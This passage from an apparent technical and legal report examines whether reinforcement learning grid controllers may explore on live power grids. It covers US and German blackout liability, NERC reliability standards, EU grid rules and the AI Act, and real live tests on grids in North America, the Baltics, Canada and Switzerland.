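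The exclusion did not cover gross negligence, which the New York Court of Appeals described in *Food Pageant, Inc. v. Consolidated Edison Co., Inc.* (1981) as a failure to exercise even slight care. A grocery chain had sued over spoiled food and lost business. Lightning had set off the power failure, but the chain argued that Con Edison had sent home the technicians who ran its reserve turbines, neglected its relays and circuit breakers, and put an inexperienced man in charge of the system that evening. The jury found gross negligence and awarded $40,500. The court upheld the verdict, citing the company's staffing decisions and an employee's failure to shed load when told to.

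In *Koch v. Consolidated Edison Co. of New York, Inc* (1984), the same court ruled that Con Edison could not reopen the finding of gross negligence from this small verdict when the city and 14 public bodies sued. Claims over the blackout exceeded $200 million in total. The city could recover for physical damage, including damage by looters, but not for lost revenue or the extra cost of running its services.

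The court set another limit on liability in *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co* (1985). Julius Strauss, aged 77, had no running water because his building's pump was electric, and he fell on the dark basement stairs on his way to fetch some. He was Con Edison's customer for his own apartment, but the landlord bought the electricity for the stairs. The majority held that Con Edison owed him nothing for the fall, because liability to everyone injured by a city-wide blackout would have no controllable limit. A dissenting judge objected that the more people a company injured through gross negligence, the less it would be liable for.

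Germany instead limits how much customers can recover. Under section 18 of its low-voltage connection ordinance, the law presumes that the network operator was at fault when an interruption damages a customer's property, unless the operator proves otherwise. Compensation is capped at €5,000 per customer unless the operator acted with intent or gross negligence. Total compensation for one event is also capped, at up to €40 million for a network with more than a million users, and only intent removes that cap. If a million customers suffered damage, they would get about €40 each. Even a grossly negligent German operator therefore has limited liability for property damage, whereas Con Edison had to rely on the courts to limit who could sue.

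### Random switching and gross negligence

None of these cases concerned a learning controller, so what follows is inference from the New York decisions.

Con Edison's operator made mistakes under pressure, in a crisis that lightning had started. A company that allowed random switching would have decided, calmly and in advance, to let a program take actions that it did not rate best. If one of those actions opened the wrong line and blacked out a city, a plaintiff could argue that choosing it at random showed a lack of even slight care. A jury would easily understand this conduct, and according to LexPlug's case summary, *Food Pageant, Inc. v. Consolidated Edison Co*, jurors may find gross negligence without expert evidence when ordinary people can understand the conduct.

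The company's own risk assessment could weaken its legal position. In the Strauss case, the court left open what would happen if a utility showed "reckless and wanton indifference to consequences measured and foreseen", which it considered worse than gross negligence. A company that had calculated a one-in-a-million chance of a $5 billion blackout would literally have measured and foreseen the consequence. It would not necessarily have been indifferent to it, but the plaintiff would have the calculation, and people who were not customers might try to use it too.

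The company would have a good reply if it had simulated every permitted action, checked what would happen if another line failed, restricted the trial to quiet hours, kept an operator ready to intervene and obtained the regulator's approval for a written plan. Slight care is a low standard, and these precautions go far beyond it. The company's estimate of the risk would then be evidence of diligence. Utilities also accept a small risk of an outage whenever they take a line out for maintenance, which is not generally considered gross negligence.

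The reply seems convincing for a trial of this kind, but it depends on having excluded the actions whose results nobody could predict. A utility that let an epsilon-greedy learner draw from its whole list of actions could not use this defence, and a New York court would probably let a jury find it grossly negligent. Regulatory approval would not protect a utility that ran a careless trial either, just as Con Edison's terms of sale did not protect it even though the regulator had approved them.

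### Why an operator would refuse even a worthwhile trial

Operators in many countries recover the cost of redispatch from customers through network charges, so if a better policy reduces that cost, most of the saving goes back to customers. *Iberian Peninsula Blackout* (Daví-Arderius and Graf, 2026) treats the choice in Spain as a trade-off between operational risk and consumer cost. The operator faces the risk. Customers hardly notice a slightly lower network charge, but a blackout brings investigators, lawsuits and a parliamentary inquiry.

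Corwin and Miles put Con Edison's own costs in 1977 at $12 million for restoration and overtime and $65 million for new equipment, together about a fifth of the total damage they recorded. The Anderson Economic Group estimated that utilities bore $1 billion to $2 billion of the damage in 2003, a similar or somewhat larger share.

Suppose a year of exploration would save $50 million, but each action had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $5 billion blackout. The expected damage over the year is $26 million, so society would come out $24 million ahead. The operator would keep 5 per cent of the saving, or $2.5 million, but bear a fifth of the damage, an expected loss of $5.3 million. That is about twice its gain, so it refuses. The engineer who would have to sign the approval has even less to gain.

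Operators now refuse some trials that would be worth making. A regulator could change this by letting them keep more of the saving, but because their liability is limited, they might then agree to trials whose expected damage exceeds the saving. An operator that kept the whole $50 million and still bore only a fifth of the damage would accept a risk of up to about nine in a million per action. At that level, the expected damage to everyone is more than $230 million a year.

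## What reliability standards, grid codes and AI law allow

An operator that judged a trial worth the risk and accepted its share of any damage would still have to follow the rules for running a grid. The main rules in North America and Europe restrict exploration indirectly, without mentioning it, by requiring operators to calculate, document or seek approval for certain things before they act.

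### Limits and assessments in North American control rooms

NERC's mandatory standards cover the bulk electric system, broadly the equipment that runs at 100,000 volts and above. The standard for real-time operation, TOP-001-6 (*Transmission Operations*), requires each transmission operator to act to maintain the reliability of its area and to keep evidence that it did, such as logs and voice recordings.

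This duty allows actions with other purposes, such as disconnecting a line for maintenance, as long as the grid stays secure. A random switching action is harder to defend, because the operator would have to explain in the log how it helped to maintain reliability when a program had picked it by chance.

The standard is more precise about limits. An interconnection reliability operating limit is one whose violation could lead to instability, a cascade or the uncontrolled separation of the grid. An operator must not exceed such a limit continuously for longer than its allowed time, which NERC's glossary caps at 30 minutes. Operators have this time so that they can respond to faults. Read literally, the rule would also let a controller take the grid past a limit for one five-minute step and then return, but another requirement obliges operators to start a corrective plan whenever they find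 that the grid has exceeded a limit, and that plan would end the experiment.

Operators must also ensure that somebody assesses the grid at least once every 30 minutes. The assessment covers the present flows and the flows after a possible fault, so it would show that opening one line of a three-line corridor had left the grid insecure. But a controller that decides every five minutes can make six decisions between two assessments, and TOP-001-6 does not require a separate calculation before each one. A companion standard, TOP-002, requires operators to analyse whether the next day's planned operations would exceed any limit. Operators cannot include in that analysis an action that a program will pick at random the next day.

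Some of the smaller requirements would have helped in Germany in 2006. Where two limits for the same equipment differ, operators must use the stricter one, which at Landesbergen would have been 2,100 amperes instead of 3,000. If an operation could lead to an emergency, they must also warn any neighbours they know would be affected and their reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees security across a wide area. A company that let a learning controller choose any action on its list could not give a useful warning, because it would not know which action was coming or which ones were dangerous.

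### Certified operators and the final decision

Another NERC standard, PER-003, requires companies to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. Because a program cannot hold one, a company cannot replace its operators with a learning controller. The standard still allows automatic control by governors, relays and other equipment, which routinely act without human approval.

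In a 2024 white paper on artificial intelligence and machine learning in real-time operations, NERC took the position that human operators should have the final input. The white paper has no legal force, but more recent documents take a similar position. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as decision support, with programs that give operators insights and recommendations. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has issued non-binding principles for using AI in industrial control systems. According to Wills, in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*, they are meant to help companies adopt AI without compromising safety, reliability or cybersecurity.

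If operators had the final decision, a controller could not explore alone, but it could still propose an uncertain action, wait for an operator to approve it, and learn from the result. Operators would need to know that the program sometimes proposes actions it does not rate best, because otherwise they could hardly be said to have made the decision. If they knew, they would probably reject those proposals when the grid was under strain.

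### Approval for automatic schemes

A Remedial Action Scheme might disconnect a power station a fraction of a second after the grid loses a major line, because the remaining lines could not carry the station's output. Such schemes can do great damage if they act at the wrong time. The 2011 Southwest blackout led to penalties partly because the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC) did not know what some of these schemes would do.

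PRC-012-2, NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes*, requires owners to get approval before putting a new scheme into service. The owner must send the reliability coordinator a description that includes the conditions the scheme responds to and the actions it takes, with a summary of any technical studies that show those actions work. The coordinator has four full calendar months to review it, unless the two sides agree on another schedule. Before the scheme can start, the owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator identifies.

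Even after approval, a planning coordinator must check at least every five years what would happen if a single component malfunctioned and the scheme acted when it should not. The grid must remain stable, without a cascade, and its currents and voltages must stay within their limits. A deliberate random action has the same effect on the grid as such a malfunction, because something switches when conditions do not call for it. A reviewer would have little reason to accept a planned experiment that could cause effects the standard rules out for a broken component. The coupler in the four-line example would fail the test, since closing it at the wrong time overloads two lines.

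The owner must also analyse every operation of the scheme within 120 days to determine whether grid conditions appropriately triggered it. Random actions fail this test because a random number triggers them. A learner that took 5,256 random actions a year would require about 14 such analyses a day. Each deficiency requires a corrective action plan within six months, and the obvious correction would be to stop exploring.

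The standard sets looser requirements for schemes that the coordinator designates as "limited impact", meaning that neither acting wrongly nor failing to act could contribute to a cascade, instability or voltage collapse. These schemes are exempt from the malfunction test above, and their owners must test them every 12 years instead of every six. They still need approval before they start operating.

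### When learning counts as a modification

An approved scheme needs new approval after a *functional modification*. NERC's definition includes changes to the conditions the scheme monitors, the actions it is designed to initiate, and its "logic beyond correcting existing errors". A learning controller changes its own logic whenever it updates its policy, so on this reading it would need new approval for every update.

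A controller that updated its policy after each five-minute decision would make about 35,000 updates during one four-month review. Its owner could instead keep the policy fixed, collect four months of results, and submit one combined update for review while the old policy stayed in service. That allows about three updates a year, so a thousand updates would take more than 300 years. Training normally takes thousands of small updates, and most policy-gradient methods need fresh data from the latest policy for each one.

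The exemption most naturally covers a repair that makes the scheme do what the coordinator approved, such as fixing a wrong setting. On that reading, a learning update is not exempt, because it makes the scheme do something nobody has reviewed. The owner might argue that learning is only the correction of errors, since the bracketed quantity in the Q-learning update rule is called the temporal-difference error, but the update would still be unreviewed.

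When a scheme changes, the coordinator has to review only the modification. This helps if an engineer alters one threshold, but it does little for a neural network. One update can slightly change every parameter in the network, and nobody can tell from the parameters which actions will change in which states, so the owner would have to test the whole policy again.

Nothing in the text prevents a coordinator and an owner from agreeing on a much faster schedule, perhaps with automated simulation tests that each new version must pass. This would make frequent retraining possible but wouldn't help with exploration, because the coordinator would still have to approve a policy that deliberately takes actions with uncertain results.

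### Whether a learned controller is a Remedial Action Scheme

All of this matters only if PRC-012-2 applies to learned controllers. FERC approved the standard in its order *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), which quotes NERC's definition of the schemes the standard covers. They must be "designed to detect predetermined System conditions and automatically take corrective actions", and those actions may include reconfiguring the grid.

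A topology controller reconfigures the grid, but it is harder to say that it responds to "predetermined" conditions. In a conventional scheme, an engineer writes down the conditions in advance, such as the loss of a certain line while the flow is above 1,000 MW. A neural network responds to whatever state it receives, including states its designers may never have considered. A learning controller fits the definition even less well, because the conditions under which it acts change as it learns.

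The definition can still be read to cover learned controllers. Many of them stay idle until a line reaches 95 per cent of its capacity, which is a predetermined condition. A frozen policy also gives a fixed response to each state, even if nobody has listed them all. And exempting unpredictable schemes would spare them the months of review required when an owner can say exactly when a scheme will act. That would defeat the purpose of the standard, which FERC approved to prevent "unintentional or unacceptable reliability risks".

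The definition also has fourteen exclusions. They matter more than the wording for many practical uses of learning:

- Controllers that regulate equipment such as transformers or reactors are excluded if they sit at the same substation as that equipment and measure only local quantities.
- Controllers that remotely switch reactors and capacitors to regulate voltage are excluded if operators would otherwise switch them by hand.
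- Generator controls, including voltage regulators and the central software that balances supply and demand, are excluded.
- Automatic sequences are excluded if only a human operator can start them.

A learning controller that adjusted one transformer or switched reactors for voltage control would therefore need no approval under PRC-012-2, nor would a program that began each switching sequence only on an operator's command. A controller that switched lines and busbars at several substations without an operator's command fits none of these exclusions and is also the most likely to start a cascading outage.

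PRC-012-2 most likely covers an autonomous topology controller on the transmission grid and requires approval each time its policy changes. This is an interpretation of the text, not a ruling by NERC or FERC. If that interpretation is wrong, the controller would still have to stay within the operating limits in TOP-001-6, but its owner would not need a coordinator's approval under PRC-012-2 before switching it on.

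### Calculation before action in Europe

In the European Union, transmission grids are governed by Regulation 2017/1485, a binding law known as the system operation guideline. Each transmission operator must set limits for voltage, short-circuit current and thermal loading. It must also list the faults it must be able to withstand, called contingencies, and simulate them at least every 15 minutes during real-time operation.

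If the simulation shows that a fault would break a limit, the operator must prepare a remedial action, such as a topology change, redispatch or a change to voltage control, and activate it when needed. When preparing it, the operator must work with any other operators concerned to assess the action's effects inside and outside its own area. It must also consider what could go wrong with the action itself, including failures and short circuits caused by topology changes.

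E.ON Netz's staff would have breached these rules in 2006, when they closed the coupler at Landesbergen without a load-flow calculation. If they had simulated the grid every 15 minutes, they would also have run at least two simulations after opening the Conneforde-Diele line, which should have shown that the grid was insecure.

The regulation comes closest to banning exploration where it requires operators to activate the most effective and economically efficient remedial actions. An epsilon-greedy learner directly conflicts with this rule because it sometimes takes an action with a lower estimated value than another. A greedy learner avoids this conflict, but it would still need a calculation of the action's effects.

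The rule applies only to remedial actions, so it does not cover exploratory switching while the grid is secure. The operator must still keep the grid secure, though it does not have to meet the N-1 criterion during a switching sequence or for the time it needs to prepare and activate a remedial action. But an operator could not reasonably treat months of exploration as one switching sequence.

Another exception allows more exploration. Unless a member state decides otherwise, an operator does not have to meet the N-1 criterion where a fault would have only local consequences within its own area. A controller could therefore explore in a part of the grid where the worst outcome would be a short outage in a few towns, without breaching this criterion. The operator would first have to show by calculation that a failure there would stay local, and would still have to keep the actual flows and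 voltages within their limits.

### Voltage limits on distribution grids

Distribution grids have fewer rules of this kind. NERC's standards mostly don't cover them, and Regulation 2017/1485 mainly covers transmission. For a controller that adjusts voltage on a feeder, the most relevant rules are standards for the voltage customers receive.

Many US state regulators rely on ANSI C84.1. For a nominal 120 volts, its normal range at the customer's connection is 114 to 126 volts, or 5 per cent either way. The voltage may be anywhere from 110 to 127 volts for limited periods, after which the utility must bring it back to the normal range.

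Europe's standard, EN 50160, applies to the mean voltage over each ten-minute period. In its long-established form, it requires 95 per cent of these means in any week to lie within 10 per cent of the nominal value, which is 207 to 253 volts for a 230-volt household supply. The remaining means may fall as low as 195.5 volts. A week has 1,008 ten-minute periods, so about 50 of them, more than eight hours in total, can be below 207 volts without breaching the standard.

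Averaging gives a controller a little more freedom. One that acts every five minutes makes two decisions in each ten-minute period. If the first decision results in 204 volts for a customer and the second in 214, the mean is about 209 volts and the period complies, even though the customer's voltage was below the limit for half of it.

The standards let the utility choose the voltage within these bands and the method of control. A typical American voltage regulator moves in steps of 0.75 volts on the 120-volt scale, so the normal range of 12 volts contains 16 steps. The usable range is smaller because every customer on the feeder must stay within the limits, and the voltage usually falls along the line. If it falls by 6 volts between the first customer and the last, eight steps remain. A learning controller could try all eight at different times of day, and neither standard would require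 approval or a record of the learning.

An action can keep voltage within the band and still cause other problems, such as too much current in a feeder or flicker, which EN 50160 limits separately. But the main danger of a single trial is a voltage outside the band, and engineers can prevent that by giving the regulator a simple limit that the learner cannot change. The rules for distribution therefore match the physical risk fairly well, because they allow the most freedom where a bad action does the least harm.

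### When the EU AI Act treats a grid controller as high-risk

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems regardless of grid voltage. It classifies some as high-risk, including those "intended to be used as safety components" in the supply of electricity. The European Commission's help pages explain that the failure of such a component could endanger lives and disrupt social and economic activities.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction may endanger them. The amended Act excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency and automation, unless their failure would endanger health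 and safety.

A topology controller that could switch lines by itself would probably fall into the high-risk category, even if a company described it as an optimisation tool for cutting redispatch costs, because a malfunction could black out a city. A program that only advises operators is harder to classify, because a person can catch its mistakes before they affect the grid. A voltage controller on one feeder, with fixed limits that it cannot override, would probably fall outside the category.

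These answers are uncertain. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, the Commission's draft guidelines treat the category as narrow, requiring a system to meet several conditions at once. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is labelled a draft for consultation. The accompanying *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

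### Learning after deployment under the AI Act

The AI Act expressly allows high-risk systems to continue learning in service. Article 15 requires their developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to address such feedback loops with suitable safeguards. A feedback loop is part of reinforcement learning, because the controller's actions determine the data it learns from next.

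Article 15 is at most a weak argument for exploring. Exploration is the standard way to correct the errors that such a loop preserves, but the article also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their life, which a controller that sometimes acts at random does not do.

Before putting a high-risk system into service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For electricity supply, the provider does this itself, without an outside body. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, defines this as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes made by continued learning do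 not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment.

The AI Act lets a provider obtain clearance for a whole range of future changes, whereas PRC-012-2 requires approval for each change of logic. The provider has to know that range in advance. If a voltage controller can choose only among eight safe steps, the provider can state that the policy will change but the voltage will stay within the band. For a topology controller that explores thousands of switching actions, the provider would have to show that no future version of the policy could choose a dangerous one. This requires a check on the actions that works whatever the policy has learned.

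The provider must also reduce the system's risks to an acceptable level and make it possible for people to oversee and stop it. A collapse as fast as the Iberian one leaves no time for a person to intervene, so a stop button alone would not give a person effective control over a topology controller that is exploring.

### Real-world tests under Article 60

The Act generally exempts research and testing before a system enters the market, but it explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, so a provider could not rely on this exemption to let a controller explore on an operating grid before it passed the conformity assessment. The exemption for systems developed and used solely for scientific research would not help much either, since a controller that runs part of a public grid also has a practical purpose.

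Article 60 requires the provider to submit a plan for such a test to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and obtain its approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. Qualified people must oversee the test. It may last only as long as necessary, up to six months, with one possible six-month extension.

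Even a full year gives only about 105,000 five-minute decisions. The time limit would leave enough decisions to fine-tune a controller that already worked, but in most cases too few to train one from scratch.

Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. They can easily disregard a recommendation or reverse a one-step change to a voltage regulator. They can also reopen a coupler after the system closes it, but they may not be able to undo the consequences, as at Landesbergen. The word "effectively" suggests that the result has to be reversible as well as the command. If so, Article 60 excludes exploratory actions that could start a cascade but allows many that could not.

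Another difficulty is that subjects of a test must generally give informed consent. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, and a household that only receives electricity may not be participating. If it were, testing on a transmission grid would be practically impossible, because all households on the grid share its frequency and could opt out only by giving up their supply.

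Finally, if a serious incident occurs during the test, the provider must report it, and must suspend or end the test unless it can reduce the risk immediately. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A blackout that operators fix overnight might not count as irreversible, but a death or serious damage to property would qualify as a serious incident on its own. The provider also remains liable for any damage, even if the authority approved the test.

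Article 60 covers tests meant to gather reliable data and verify that a system complies with the Act, and it is not obvious that training counts as such a test. A provider could argue that a learning system can only be tested while it is learning. That argument is reasonable if the provider intends to let the controller learn in service, but less convincing if the controller will run with a frozen policy.

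### When the AI Act's rules begin to apply

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems in electricity supply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so Article 15 and the conformity assessment do not yet bind providers of grid controllers. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared and that the others were still under development.

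Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the article that classifies systems as high-risk. It is therefore unclear how far Article 60 binds a company that wants to test a grid controller before December 2027.

If a company put a controller into service before that date, the high-risk duties would apply to it only after a significant change in the controller's design. Whether a controller changes its design when it updates its own policy is open to interpretation, because its behaviour could change completely while the learning method, the inputs and the list of actions stayed the same.

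### Which rules forbid exploration

| Rule | Effect on online exploration |
|---|---|
| TOP-001-6 | Forbids staying beyond a critical limit for too long, for any reason; has no rule on learning itself |
| NERC operator certification | Forbids replacing certified staff with a program; silent on learning |
| PRC-012-2, if it covers learned controllers | Requires approval before service and after each change of policy, which a continuously learning controller cannot obtain in practice |
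| Regulation 2017/1485 | Forbids choosing a remedial action believed to be worse; requires a calculation of its effects beforehand |
| ANSI C84.1 and EN 50160 | Silent, as long as customers' voltages comply |
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 43 (from December 2027) | Allow continued learning within limits that the provider has documented in advance |
| AI Act, Article 60 | Allows approved tests of up to a year if people can effectively reverse the decisions |

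No rule in the table forbids all online exploration. The European rule on remedial actions comes closest, but it forbids only deliberately inferior choices in response to a security problem. The other obstacles for transmission grids are requirements that operators know beforehand what an action will do. A controller that explores without bounds conflicts with these requirements because it tries actions whose effects are unknown.

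Most of these requirements add little to the physical case against exploration. An operator that can calculate that every permitted action is harmless has removed the main reason to worry and can also satisfy most of the rules. A trial without that assurance would be reckless even if there were no rules.

PRC-012-2 is the main exception. On the reading above, it would block a topology controller that learned continuously, even if independent checks made each action safe, because every update would need a new review. Since this obstacle comes from the standard's wording rather than the grid, NERC could remove it by following the AI Act and letting a coordinator approve a range of future changes in advance. The owner would still have to prove that every policy in that range was safe.

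## Live tests that grid operators do carry out

Grid operators sometimes deliberately disturb a working grid to see how it responds. In western North America they have done this every year since 1999. A Canadian utility changed the voltage supplied to about 6,000 buildings on alternate days for a year. In February 2025, the three Baltic states ran their grid on its own for more than a day to test whether they could. These tests are the best factual evidence against a blanket ban on exploration, because all took place while the grid was serving customers.

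### Probing the western grid for oscillations

Generators in distant parts of a grid can swing against each other, as they did in Iberia before the 2025 blackout. Each pattern of swinging, called a mode, has its own frequency and a damping ratio, which measures how fast the swings die away. At a damping ratio of 9 per cent, each swing is a little over half the size of the one before. If the ratio falls below zero, the swings grow until equipment trips.

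Engineers can estimate damping from the small fluctuations that are always present in power flows. In 2008 slides from NASPI, an industry group for synchronised grid measurements, an engineer doubted that this was accurate enough for real-time use and asked whether probing the system would work better. Computer models don't remove the need for measurements. WECC's *Modes of Inter Area Power Oscillations in the WI* uses simulations to propose two modes in British Columbia, but presents its model-based results as preliminary until field measurements confirm them.

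The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest, therefore tests the real grid. Its *PDCI Probing and Chief Joseph Brake Test Plan* (2025) describes two kinds of disturbance. In the first, staff vary the power on the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line between Oregon and Los Angeles, by up to 20 MW in either direction. They vary it at single frequencies between 0.1 and 1 Hz for a few cycles each, and later with a noise-like signal for 20 minutes.

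In the second, they switch on the Chief Joseph braking resistor, which absorbs 1,400 MW for half a second. Because the pulse is so short, it uses only 194 kWh, about what an American household uses in a week. If the spinning machines on the western grid store 500,000 megajoules, the pulse should lower the frequency by about 0.04 Hz, according to the formula for connecting a block of customers after a blackout.

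Bonneville allows the tests only when the grid is within its operating limits and its detection system shows no oscillations. The intertie must be carrying more than 1,000 MW, so the probing signal is never more than 2 per cent of the flow. The main north-south mode must normally have a damping ratio above 9 per cent. Damping matters because small pushes at a mode's own frequency build up, eventually producing a swing about $1/(2\zeta)$ times the effect of a steady push of the same size, where $\zeta$ is the damping ratio. This factor is less than 6 at 9 per cent damping and 50 at 1 per cent.

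Four managers must approve the plan, and staff notify the other transmission operators in the west the day before each test. The test director can suspend the test if oscillations appear or if control-room staff are too busy. Any disturbance during probing ends the test immediately.

*Use of the WECC WAMS in Wide Area Probing Tests* reports that 20 MW of probing in 2005 and 2006 roughly doubled the natural background noise and caused negligible interference. Others later built a prototype controller that damps oscillations by varying the power on the Pacific DC Intertie. In *Open-loop testing results for the pacific DC intertie wide area damping controller*, Trudnowski reports using it for live probing of up to 125 MW in either direction, and says its design drew on nearly a decade of simulation, analysis and tests on the real system. Before the controller could respond to its own measurements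 on the live grid, Pierre, Elliott and colleagues simulated the planned tests to find any unsafe behaviour.

So engineers have already developed a controller partly through experiments on a live transmission grid. But people did the learning, over several years, and simulated the resulting controller before they connected it. A reinforcement learner would revise its own policy during the experiment.

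### The Baltic test of February 2025

The Baltic test was much larger relative to the grid. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had long relied on the Russian system to regulate their frequency. According to *In one heartbeat with Europe* (2025), published by the Latvian transmission operator AST, they disconnected from that system at 09:09 on 8 February 2025 and planned to join the continental European grid about 29 hours later. In between, the three national operators controlled the frequency themselves for the first time. OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, reports that the operators had brought nearly all the region's power plants online.

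The operators switched generators on and off and watched the frequency. A generating unit at Elektrėnai in Lithuania also disconnected unexpectedly. According to AST's *Frequency stability tests in the Baltic countries have been successful*, supply remained stable, and AST counted the disconnection as an additional test. Total consumption was only about 3,400 MW, so losing one large unit was a serious disturbance. Switchgear Magazine's *Estonian, Latvian, and Lithuanian Power Systems Successfully Synchronised With Continental Europe* reports a frequency deviation of 0.4 Hz that day, a fifth of the 2 Hz deviation that would probably collapse a grid.

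The operators also varied the voltage on the 330,000-volt network. According to the Council of the European Union (2025), the changes stayed within the plan and the frequency tests did not affect consumers. In November, after months of monitoring, the continental operators confirmed that the Baltic grids met the key technical requirements for a permanent connection (Lithuanian Ministry of Energy, *Continental European TSOs announce completion of synchronisation project*, 2025).

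This test shows that operators will accept a large disturbance if they can learn something valuable enough from it. The three countries needed to know whether they could maintain their power supply if they lost their connection to the rest of Europe. There is a much weaker case for letting a learning controller experiment to find out whether one switching action is slightly better than another.

### Lower voltage on alternate days

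Utilities experiment more freely on distribution grids. In *conservation voltage reduction*, they lower the voltage slightly to save energy. The saving depends on what customers have plugged in, so a utility cannot calculate it from a model of its wires. American utilities commonly measure it by lowering the voltage every other day and comparing the two sets of days, according to *Conservation Voltage Reduction and Volt-VAR Optimization*.

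NB Power's *Conservation Voltage Reduction* (2021) describes a trial of this kind on ten feeders in New Brunswick, Canada. For a year, the utility alternated between about 125 volts and 118 to 120 volts at its substations, switching at 4 a.m. Smart meters in 688 buildings let staff check that no customer's voltage fell too low.

The voltage reduction averaged 5 per cent and cut energy use by 3.4 per cent, or 1.67 GWh, so each 1 per cent reduction in voltage saved about 0.7 per cent of energy. A more cautious analysis, which allowed for pandemic restrictions, gave 1.4 GWh. In winter, each 1 per cent reduction saved only about 0.5 per cent at three of the four substations, because electric heaters give off less heat at a lower voltage and run for longer. The reduction seems to have done little harm. At the Fredericton substation, an issue with a customer limited the reduced-voltage days to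 16 that summer, compared with 37 normal days.

NB Power's test was very close to exploration. The utility had two actions, normal and lower voltage, and used normal voltage on about half the days to measure the difference, even though it expected the lower voltage to save energy. Alternating the days also partly makes up for being unable to reset the grid, because analysts can compare the same customers at both voltages and adjust for the weather. NB Power followed a fixed schedule, whereas a reinforcement learner would have changed it as results came in. That would probably have been no more dangerous, since the voltage would have stayed in the same range.

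In England, Northern Powergrid used smart meter readings to adjust the voltage of about 15,000 customers. *Smart meter insights* (Shillitoe, 2025) estimates that a 3 per cent voltage reduction would save these customers £337,000 a year, assuming that 1 per cent less voltage means 1 per cent less energy. With NB Power's ratio of 0.7, the saving would be about £236,000. The ratio for these customers may differ from both, and only a live trial can establish it. The company's main worries about extending the scheme from two substations to about 400 are practical, such as unreliable meter readings and a shortage of control-room staff.

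### Feedback optimisation in a Swiss distribution grid

A controller can also use feedback from a live grid without exploring. *Deployment of an Online Feedback Optimization Controller for Reactive Power Flow Optimization* (Ortmann, Rubin and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that went live in December 2022 on a distribution grid supplying 100,000 people in northern Switzerland. It adjusts the reactive power of 16 solar inverters, with a combined rating of 800 kilovolt-amperes, to earn payments from the operator of the higher-voltage grid while keeping voltages within their limits.

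In its simplest form, without limits, the method repeats the step

$$q_{k+1} = q_k - \alpha \nabla f(q_k),$$

where $q_k$ is the reactive power at step $k$, $f$ is the cost and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The controller measures the flow, moves the set-point a little in the direction that lowers the cost, and measures again. To respect the voltage limits, it also needs to know how much a small change in reactive power changes the voltage, which engineers call the sensitivity. In Switzerland they calculated the sensitivity from a model and kept it constant.

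The formula changes only the set-point, not the policy, although it looks like a learning rule. The controller never takes an action to gain information. If measurements stop for five minutes, the controller returns the inverters to a power factor of 1, at which they exchange no reactive power. The inverters switch to this setting themselves if they lose contact with the controller.

The engineers still found two problems during the deployment. At low output, the inverters produced the opposite kind of reactive power from what the controller requested, because older standards did not require them to follow such commands accurately. Commands also needed about four minutes to take effect, although the applicable standard allows voltage violations to last only one minute. A simulator that assumed the equipment worked as instructed would not have shown either problem. No voltage violation occurred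 in the first months, so the engineers could not observe how well the controller corrects one.

This controller would need little change to explore. Engineers can find the sensitivity by changing an input slightly and observing the result, or let the controller estimate it from measurements as it runs. *Experimental Validation of Feedback Optimization in Power Distribution Grids* (Ortmann, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment that compared feedback with calculating the best settings from a model. The calculation needed an accurate model and measurements of every load, whereas feedback needed only the sensitivities, which engineers could obtain from data.

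### What reinforcement learning controllers have learned live

No reinforcement learning controller is publicly known to have learned by acting on a public grid or a microgrid. The real-world deployments that Su and colleagues list are in gas turbines, coal-fired power stations and building cooling. A company could have run a grid trial without publishing it.

Some projects sound like exceptions but did not involve exploration on a live grid. *Two-stage Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-VAR Control in Active Distribution Networks* (Liu and Wu, 2020) proposes a voltage controller that trains offline and then keeps learning "online", but it tests both stages in simulation. In Japan, Chubu Electric Power Grid has used artificial intelligence for voltage control since May 2023. According to *Utilization of artificial intelligence for voltage and reactive power control* (Fukuzawa,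 2026), its models learned from a year of recorded grid data and now assist the operators.

Live learning has gone further in homes. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a month-long trial in which a controller heated a house while updating its own parameters. Its designers could use little of what it learned. The weight it gave to the cost of running the heat pump quickly fell to zero, for reasons they could not explain, and the weight for backup heating was still changing when the month ended.

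One reason was that the researchers had not made the controller try unusual actions, because they wanted to compare it with another method under normal conditions. Any controller that learns on a live grid without exploring could have the same problem. If it takes only sensible actions, it collects data safely, but the data may contain too little information to determine its parameters.

*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024) describes a learner that trained online while managing a home battery and an electric car charger. This was possible because a safety layer corrected unsafe commands before they reached the equipment, though the layer remained error-prone. *HomeLabGym* (2024) describes another home battery controller, which trained only in simulation and earned 2 per cent less reward in a real test home than in the simulator. Because this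 gap is so small, live learning would probably add little.

### Why buildings and data centres are different

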